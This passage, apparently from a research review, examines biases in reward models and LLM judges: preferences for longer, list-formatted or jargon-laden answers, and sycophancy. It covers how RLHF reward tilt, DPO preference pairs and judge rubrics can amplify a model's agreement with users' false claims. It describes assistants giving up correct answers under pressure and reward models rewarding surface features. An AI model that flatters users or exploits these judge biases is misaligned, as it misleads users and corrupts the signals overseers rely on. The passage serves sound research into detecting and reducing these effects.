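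The three models may also have been trained differently. Zhou and colleagues don't give the models' training data or settings. If the released models are Malik and colleagues' best runs for each backbone, they share a data mixture but not necessarily the same settings. Adding only a second pass through the data moved one of Malik and colleagues' category scores by 15 points, more than any gap in the table except those for concrete detail and race.

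A reward model whose backbone had no post-training is about as biased toward long and heavily formatted answers as the two whose backbones did, so post-training of the backbone is unlikely to be the main source of the bias. That leaves pretraining, which all three models share, and preference data, which they probably share. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges acquire such preferences during pretraining, but their results fit either explanation.

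The test for concrete detail is the exception. It adds specific numbers and technical terms to the worse answer, and the reward model built on the pretrained checkpoint changed its choice at least twice as often as the others. Two different post-training recipes led to similarly low rates, so the difference is less likely to come from particular settings. But it could reflect ability instead of preference, because a reward model needs some knowledge to detect that an impressive detail is wrong.

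The sensitivity rate also doesn't count pairs that a reward model got wrong before the rewriting and right afterwards. Accuracy, which reflects changes in both directions, fell by 15.2 points with the pretrained backbone, 14.2 with Llama Instruct and 12.9 with Tülu. The order of the two post-trained backbones therefore depends on the measure, which is another reason not to read much into small gaps.

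### One backbone with different preference data

Two other reward models in the benchmark are also built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A third was trained on the same preference data as one of them but is built on a different language model.

| Reward model | Backbone | Preference pairs | Length | Formatting | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | up to 350,000 | 38.2% | 35.2% | 23.3% |
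| Skywork, first series | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | about 77,000 | 22.2% | 46.8% | 20.6% |
| Skywork-V2 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26 million | 15.5% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| Skywork-V2 | Qwen3 8B | 26 million | 12.5% | 22.2% | 11.4% |

Among reward models built on the same backbone, sensitivity to length ranges from 15.5% to 38.2% and sensitivity to formatting from 20.4% to 46.8%. When the training data is the same 26 million pairs, replacing Llama with Qwen changes each figure by at most 3 percentage points, even though the two backbones come from different companies and differ in both pretraining and post-training. This suggests that a reward model's own training affects these sensitivities much more than its backbone does, at least after training on so much data.

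The amount of data isn't the whole explanation, since the first Skywork model had the fewest pairs but was less sensitive to length than Malik and colleagues' model, and the developers also used different training methods. A large dataset may also lower sensitivity by making a reward model better at recognising quality, without weakening its preference for long answers. The average lead of better answers over worse ones gives some indication of this. Rewriting cut that lead by 36% for Malik and colleagues' Llama Instruct model but by only 7% for the Skywork-V2 one, whose original lead was over six times as large in points. But the two models score on different scales, so we can't tell from the leads how much of the difference comes from being better at recognising quality.

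### Judges from four providers

Prompted judges, which have no preference data of their own, also differ in their taste for length and formatting. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. To test formatting, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers to 50 questions in markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text, and in plain prose with the same content. To test length, the same model expanded short answers, from an average of 64 words to 178, with elaboration that was meant to add no new facts. A judge with no bias should call every pair a tie. The score is

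bias = share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer − share for the other answer

It runs from −1 to +1, and Soumik averaged the formatting scores over both orders of the answers.

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Complete answer over truncated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
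| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

The last column is a control for the length test. A score near or below zero could mean that a judge recognizes padding, or that it prefers short answers regardless of what they leave out. To distinguish these, Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging about 485 words, and cut each at the end of a sentence, keeping roughly 40% of its length. The longer answer in each pair is therefore better. Claude chose it in all 25 pairs and GPT-4o in 24, so neither simply prefers short answers.

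The control is less informative about the Llama and Gemini judges. They also chose most or all of the complete answers, but a judge that chose by length alone would do the same. Soumik concludes that these judges favour length regardless of quality, but neither test can establish this.

Claude's preference for shorter answers is also uncertain. A score of −0.12 means the shorter answer won six more of the 50 pairs than the longer one, and a judge with no preference could easily get that result by chance. The gap of 0.56 between Claude and Llama is much harder to attribute to chance.

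To find out whether markdown simply makes an answer easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% for Claude and 53% for GPT-4o. Soumik interprets the gaps as bias in every judge except GPT-4o. But the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. People with a slight preference for markdown will still often choose prose, while a judge with an equally slight preference can choose markdown almost every time if its verdicts vary little. A fairer comparison would measure how much better the prose answer has to be before the judge chooses it.

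The preference for markdown also depends on the subject. Claude always chose markdown for mathematics and factual questions. In creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o favoured prose. A different mix of questions would therefore change the overall scores and perhaps the judges' ranking.

These differences are consistent with judges inheriting preferences from their backbones. The two Gemini judges score alike on formatting and both favour longer answers. But the judges differ in pretraining, post-training and size, and their developers publish little about the preference data used in post-training, so the comparison can't show where the preferences come from. The two preferences are separable, since Claude scores close to the Gemini judges on formatting but far from them on length. To trace either preference to a stage of training, researchers would need to test successive checkpoints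 of one model on the same pairs. Nik Khah and Bahreini ran a similar test with stories and found that post-training made judges more sensitive to length.

Newer judges don't seem to be less biased overall. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on judges and subtracted the verdict changes expected by chance. The median judge among five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 because of the biasing features, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

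### Patterns in the preference data

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, argue that such biases come from the preference data. They tested four reward models trained on Skywork data, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. To make each pair, GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than the first rewrite and the original answer, helps cancel the side effects of rewriting, a safeguard that JudgeBiasBench lacks.

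For each feature, three people also judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human choice. The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The reward models chose answers with lists or similar structure in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. By this test, the reward models overrate length compared with people, but not formatting.

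The raters' liking for structure contrasts with the 57% preference for markdown in Soumik's small study. The difference could come from the questions, the raters or the way each researcher produced the pairs. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' appendix, an instruction to remove flattery appears where the instruction to remove structure should be. This is presumably a copying mistake, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the pairs would not isolate formatting.

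The published agreement figure implies that all three raters made the same choice in only about one in six length pairs, so a reward model that disagrees with the majority on a single pair isn't necessarily wrong. The overall rates are more reliable, and the human and reward-model rates show opposite preferences on length. A reward model's greater consistency could explain the markdown gap, but it can't by itself explain this one.

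To look for the source, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one of the two answers was structured as a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a lead of 0.64 points. A reward model that learned exactly this lead would choose the list in every pair where nothing else differed, because it always picks the answer with the higher score. The data alone could therefore produce a near-unanimous preference for lists, with no contribution from the backbone and no exaggeration by the reward model. (Some of the listed answers were probably better in other ways too, which would make the lead due to formatting smaller.)

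The same explanation works less well for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length had about the same correlation with the choices in the Skywork sample as with people's choices in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly preferred the shorter answer. The sample therefore gives little evidence of a preference for longer answers in the data, yet the reward models favoured them. Something else must have contributed, and the backbone is one candidate.

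Earlier preference data is another possible cause. Two of the four reward models, the pair by Rui Yang and colleagues that prefer "love" and "freedom", were trained on about 632,000 other comparisons before the Skywork data. The main results are averages over all four models, so they can't show whether the Gemma-based and Llama-based models differ in their preference for length. Separate results for each model would help, since the pair shares its preference data but has different backbones.

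Skywork's labels also reflect more than human taste. The collection includes OffsetBias, a dataset whose rejected answers were written to look attractive while containing serious errors. These pairs should discourage a reward model from favoring surface features, though other pairs in the collection encourage it to some extent.

### Repair with added examples

If preference data can create a bias, it should also be able to remove one. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model on up to 1,000 examples for each feature, most or all of them these new pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

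| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |

The preference for longer answers shrank after the repair, but the reward models didn't clearly agree with people more often about which answer was better. For structure, they may have agreed less, which is unsurprising because they had matched people before the repair. The repair worked more clearly for jargon. Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed in any of the runs.

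The ease of the repair doesn't show where the bias came from. A thousand examples might weaken a preference inherited from the backbone as effectively as one learned from earlier comparisons. Puri and Prakash similarly used a thousand pairs to reverse a preference for sound advice.

Zhou and colleagues took a similar approach with more biases. For each ordinary preference pair, GPT-4o wrote additional rejected answers that contained a subtle error and emphasised a biasing feature. They then trained reward models with an extension of the Bradley-Terry loss that compares the chosen answer with all the rejected ones at once. Average sensitivity to the nine biases fell from 31.2% to 9.3% for a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and from 33.3% to 12.2% for one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Most of the improvement came from the added answers, which reduced the Qwen figure to 14.4% even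 with the ordinary loss.

These runs also give a better-controlled comparison of backbones than the released models do, because Zhou and colleagues used the same data and settings for both. The Llama-based model was less sensitive in all three training versions, including one with OffsetBias examples, but only by 2 to 3 points, while the choice of data made a difference of about 20 points. However, both backbones are post-trained, and the averages could hide a larger difference in sensitivity to length or formatting alone.

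The training may have overcorrected. The repaired Llama-based model chose the better answer in 77.2% of the original pairs and 83.7% of the rewritten ones, although the rewriting was supposed to make the choice harder. None of the 18 judges in the main comparison improved after rewriting. In both the training data and the test, the worse answer has the feature, so a reward model can do well by treating length or formatting as a sign of a bad answer. An assistant trained on its scores might learn to avoid lists and explanations that users need. Adding the feature to the better answer in half of the test pairs would show whether the reward model had become neutral or had learned the opposite bias.

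The effect on general accuracy was mixed. The repaired Llama-based model gained 2.8 points on RM-Bench and lost 4 on JudgeBench, both standard benchmarks for judges.

### Prompts and statistical corrections

Developers who use a commercial model as a judge usually can't retrain it, so they have to change the prompt or adjust the verdicts. Soumik tried several prompting strategies. Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict lowered the formatting score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it raised the length score for four of the five judges, with the largest increase for GPT-4o, from −0.04 to +0.26.

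A second strategy combined step-by-step analysis with a scoring rubric, ran the prompt with the answers in both orders, and declared a tie if the verdicts differed. All five judges then favoured longer answers, by 0.14 to 0.56. Claude's slight preference for shorter answers became a slight preference for longer ones. Differences in length bias between providers therefore depend partly on the prompt, so a score from one prompt is a poor measure of what a judge inherited.

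The combined strategy nevertheless brought some judges closer to human verdicts on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. Claude's agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 63.5% to 71.0%. Part of Flash's gain may come from declaring more ties. Ties made up 24% of the human verdicts, and their share of Flash's verdicts rose from 4% under the simple prompt to 16% under the combined one. A developer who chose a prompt by its agreement with people could thus end up with a judge that has a stronger bias towards length.

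*Auditing the Judge*, a preprint that researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University posted in November 2026, describes a way to correct a judge's judgements after they are made. The researchers first search cases where the judge's judgements differ from people's for features that might explain the difference. They then take cases where the judgements match, alter one feature at a time, and measure how the judge's judgements change. A regression uses these measurements to remove each feature's estimated effect from new judgements, without retraining the judge.

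According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, rewriting answers as comprehensive lists had the largest effect of the five features compared, reversing 28.6% of verdicts on average across judges and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. In a separate test, changes in length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts. This can be consistent with GPT-4o's near-neutral scores in Soumik's study, because a judge can change many verdicts in both directions and still have no overall preference for longer answers.

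EconoTimes reports that the regression corrected only about 31.8% of the shifts that the biases caused. The method also depends on human judgements to identify the features, so it can't correct a preference that the judge and the human raters share.

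## Preference for answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy means favouring answers that agree with the user's stated view, even when that view is wrong. Many assistants are sycophantic when they answer questions, so a reward model or judge built on one might score agreeable answers too highly. But a reward model could also learn this preference from human labels, whatever its backbone. There are therefore three separate questions: whether labels favour agreement, whether reward models learn to reward it, and whether they inherit this preference from their backbones.

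### Agreement in human preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To test whether human labels could have taught this behaviour, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a logistic regression used those features to predict which answer the human chose. It predicted correctly on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of being chosen, though not always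 the best, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 56% chance of being chosen corresponds to a reward lead of only 0.24.

This analysis doesn't separate users who are wrong from users who are right, and agreeing with a user who is right is correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a Gemini model to rate how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

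| Preference data | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena voters clearly favoured agreement even with moral claims that the grader, Gemini, labelled invalid, while the Community Alignment annotators, who came from five countries, slightly disfavoured it. A reward model could therefore learn quite different preferences about agreement from different human datasets. The second column depends on Gemini's labels, which some of the voters may have disagreed with.

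### Reward tilt

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a reward model will make an assistant more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and divide the old policy's answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. The reward tilt is

tilt = average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers

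The best new policy multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), where β is the penalty for moving away from the old policy. Let p be the share of the old policy's answers that agree. Let A be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers and C the average over the correcting ones. Then

new share of agreeing answers = pA / (pA + (1 − p)C)

The share rises exactly when A is greater than C. (As in Christian and colleagues' paper, β in the original is the reciprocal of the β used here.)

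Suppose the old policy agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer 1 point and every correcting answer 0. With β at 1, A is 2.72 and C is 1, so training raises the share of agreeing answers to 40%. If the scores were reversed, the share would fall to 8%.

The sign of the tilt determines the direction of the change when training is weak, but a few very high scores can reverse that direction when training is stronger. Suppose all agreeing answers still score 1, while a tenth of the corrections are excellent and score 5 and the rest score 0. Corrections then average 0.5, so the tilt is +0.5. With β at 10, the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 20.6%. Lowering β to 1 makes training stronger, and the share instead falls from 20% to 4% because training strongly favours the excellent corrections.

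Shapira and colleagues measured tilt in real reward models using prompts from Sharma and colleagues' tests. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. The tilt was positive, meaning toward the user's view, for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a reward model pick the best of several answers from another language model. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less sycophantic on the others.

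A reward model that ignored both agreement and accuracy would have a positive tilt on about half of the prompts by chance. These reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, and some of the positive tilts may have occurred because the model did not identify the correct answer. The researchers also acknowledge that the agreeing answers may have been more encouraging in style. In some of the listed prompts, the user suggests the correct answer, so part of the tilt is harmless if those prompts count towards the total.

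Scoring the same two answers with and without the user's opinion would be a better test of sycophancy:

effect of the opinion = lead of the wrong answer when the user suggests it − its lead when the user suggests nothing

Each lead is the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary zero point cancels. If a wrong answer scores 2 points below the right one when the user gives no opinion, and 0.5 points below when the user suggests it, then the user's opinion has narrowed the gap by 1.5 points. The tilt would not show this change, because the right answer scores higher in both cases.

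Shapira and colleagues used reward models with different backbones: DeBERTa-v3, with about 0.4 billion parameters, OpenLLaMA 3B, and Beaver-7B, which belongs to the Llama family. All three had a positive tilt on a similar share of prompts. But the models also differ in size and architecture, and the researchers did not train them on the same preference data, so the comparison can't isolate the backbone's effect.

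Their theory can't isolate it either. It traces the tilt to human labels by assuming unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit any pattern of scores, and under those assumptions the starting weights make no difference. If the labels also follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the tilt is positive exactly when labellers' log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive on average. The tilt can therefore be negative even when labellers usually prefer agreement. For example, if they chose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, they would choose it 54% of the time overall, but the tilt would be slightly negative.

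Sharma and colleagues found that optimising answers against the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. The reward model also sometimes scored a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake above one that corrected it, as people did. When the researchers added a dialogue in which the user asked for truthful answers before the prompt, the reward model selected more truthful ones. It could evidently distinguish some truthful answers that it did not normally score highest.

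In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed this to placing too much weight on short-term preference signals in post-training. That explanation concerns the feedback rather than preferences a reward model inherited.

### Sycophancy before and after post-training

A reward model can inherit sycophancy only if its backbone has it, and researchers have disagreed about whether pretrained models are sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. In 2023, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests,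 about views on language research, with OpenAI's models. The pretrained models showed little or no sycophancy, and only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, mostly on multiple-choice questions that the model could answer correctly by itself. They measured how far a claim such as "I think the answer is B" moved the model's probabilities:

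push = the correct answer's lead without the claim − its lead with the claim

The lead is the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and the one the user suggests. If a claim has a push of 2, a model with a lead of 1 will change its answer and a model with a lead of 3 won't. Post-training made the lead over the next-best answer between two and twenty times as large. A post-trained model may therefore change its answers less often than the pretrained model it came from, while giving the user's claim just as much weight. A developer who counted only changed answers could mistake a confident backbone for one that ignores the user's opinion.

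In every pretrained model, a claim raised the probability of the answer it named, and a professor's claim raised it more than a claim from a stranger who was nearly always wrong. This order mostly held after post-training. But much of the effect came from simply mentioning an answer, since the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

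When the user responded to an answer by asking "Are you sure?" and expressing doubt, the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, but the released post-trained models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the instruction-tuned checkpoint gave way most, and DPO reduced the effect. Yao and colleagues conclude that models learn to defer to a claim in the prompt during pretraining, and to give way to an objection during post-training.

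This distinction explains some of the conflicts in earlier research, but not the one between Perez and nostalgebraist, who both measured agreement with an opinion in the prompt. Their results may differ because they tested different companies' models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on opinion questions from Perez and colleagues. The pretrained versions of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the user 71% to 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Pretrained models can therefore be sycophantic on this kind of test, even if OpenAI's earlier ones were not.

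The same study followed each lineage through post-training. These are the results for Tülu 3:

| Checkpoint | Agrees with the user's opinion | Gives up a correct answer | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 72.1% | 59.0% | 47.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after instruction tuning | 84.8% | 50.9% | 74.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 92.0% | 45.1% | 73.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 93.5% | 45.7% | 74.0% |

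(Social sycophancy is an average of four measures of how often the model reassures users, avoids direct advice or accepts their framing of a problem.)

Instruction tuning accounts for all of the rise in social sycophancy and more than half of the rise in agreement with opinions. Instruction-tuned checkpoints were about as sycophantic as the finished models, averaged over the three lineages and three tests. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is not the main cause, but note that it may have contributed indirectly, because stronger models that had been through preference tuning wrote much of the instruction data.

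In the middle column, the pretrained model gave up its answers most often, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues. But in this test the user objected up to four times, adding reasons and then citations, whereas in Yao and colleagues' test the user objected without giving a reason. Pretrained models also wrote more malformed replies, which makes their scores less reliable. A checkpoint can rank high on one test and low on another, so "sycophantic backbone" is too vague a label for an experiment.

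### From the backbone to the evaluator

Comparing the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with the final Tülu 3, which was trained from it, gives a rough check on whether reward models inherit this preference. Tülu 3 agreed with users' opinions much more often than the pretrained model. But two of Malik and colleagues' reward models, one built on each, were about equally likely on JudgeBiasBench to switch to a worse answer that agreed with the user.

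This is some evidence against strong inheritance, at least after training on several hundred thousand comparisons, which could have removed an initial difference. But the two reward models may have had different training settings, and agreeing with an opinion is a different task from scoring an agreeable answer.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, compared two other reward models. They had the assistant OpenChat-3.5 comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and used each reward model to choose the best of up to 32 comments. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with UltraRM, which is built on Llama 2 13B, and less with Starling-RM, which is built on the chat version of Llama 2 7B.

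Starling-RM, which was built on a chat assistant, was less sycophantic than UltraRM. If reward models inherited sycophancy from post-training, it should have been more sycophantic. But Starling-RM is also smaller, and its preference data was entirely synthetic, while UltraRM's included human choices. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that either difference could explain the result.

They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to detect sycophantic answers. It classified 94% of test examples correctly, and subtracting its score from the reward made the chosen comments less sycophantic. They did not run the probe on the backbone, so it is unclear whether the signal it detects existed before reward training. Reducing the preference doesn't show where it came from either, and the same is true of Bharadwaj and colleagues' repairs for length and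 jargon.

An LLM judge's verdict depends on the format of the question as well as on the model. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) found that language models endorsed a user's counterargument more often when it came as a follow-up in conversation than when they were asked to evaluate both positions together. Casual feedback also swayed the models more than a formal critique did. A model that agrees with users too readily in conversation can therefore still be a reasonable judge of the same dispute. This is less reassuring for reward models, because they usually read the user's messages before the answer they score.

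### Transfer through preference pairs

A language model can also pass on sycophancy through training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies this in OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute. Part of OLMo 3's preference data always labels the answer from Qwen3 32B as better than the answer from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B.

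The researchers challenged models' correct answers to 1,000 factual questions. The instruction-tuned OLMo 3 gave up 12% of its answers. After DPO on the Qwen pairs, it gave up 35%. After DPO on the same pairs with the labels reversed, so that the small model's answers counted as better, it gave up only 0.6%.

The labels in OLMo 3's full preference data did not openly reward agreement. About 5.9% of the chosen answers agreed with a view expressed by the user, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time.

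Blank and colleagues explain the result through DPO's implicit reward. If one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the log ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to an answer. Training therefore moves the student towards whatever distinguishes the large Qwen model from the small one, and the large one was 22.5 times as likely to give up a correct answer. Across 15 students with different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. However, larger teachers tended to be more sycophantic, so some of this relationship could reflect the teachers' difference in ability rather than in sycophancy.

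Sycophancy fell slightly after DPO for Tülu 3, whose preference pairs came from many models. It more than doubled when the researchers replaced the answers in those pairs with ones from the two Qwen models. The same prompts can therefore lead to very different behaviour depending on which models wrote the answers.

Counting agreeable answers, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with human preference data, would not reveal this kind of transfer. Blank and colleagues trained only assistants, so the transfer may not occur in a reward model with a scoring layer. Training such reward models on the original and reversed Qwen pairs would show whether it does.

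### Transfer through a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria that an LLM judge uses to score answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric favoured answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

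For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained on the opposites. This gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points after ten steps. Emphasising the value led to more inappropriate agreement than emphasising its opposite for all 20 values, with the largest difference, 6 points, for supportiveness. Training with a neutral judge led to a rate of 37.9%, so emphasising the values accounted for about two-thirds of the average gap.

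This route doesn't require shared weights. Claude Opus wrote criteria that reflected its understanding of what it means to be supportive, a judge used them to produce scores, and those scores changed a model from another company. A developer could choose a backbone with no sycophancy and still introduce it by asking an aligned assistant to write the criteria.

The researchers had searched for values likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, so the 3-point gap doesn't estimate the effect of an ordinary rubric. With 20 randomly chosen values, some gaps were positive and others negative. The experiment also can't show that the preference for agreement came from Claude's training, since a person asked to define supportiveness might write a similar definition. Having several language models and several people write rubrics for the same values would show how much the result depends on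 the writer.

### An experiment that varies only the backbone

No published experiment appears to have trained reward models on the same preference data from backbones that differ only in sycophancy. Researchers could do this by fine-tuning two copies of one checkpoint, one on answers that accept users' false claims and the other on closely matched answers that correct them. They would then train both copies as reward models on the same comparisons.

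To measure inheritance, the researchers would compare how much the user's opinion affects each reward model's scores, using answers that neither backbone wrote. The user should be right in some prompts, because a backbone trained to correct people may have learned to oppose them whatever they claim. Scores from copies of the reward models saved during training would show whether any difference fades, as the gap between Llama and Gemma on agency and communion partly did.

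The two fine-tuned copies could also serve directly as LLM judges. Each would compare the same pairs of answers with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. This would distinguish sycophancy from the general shift in standards that Garg found in judges with different characters.

An easier first step would be to run the with-and-without-opinion test on the reward models that Malik and colleagues have already released. A gap between these models would not prove inheritance, because their backbones differ in more than sycophancy, but the test would show whether the full experiment is worth running.
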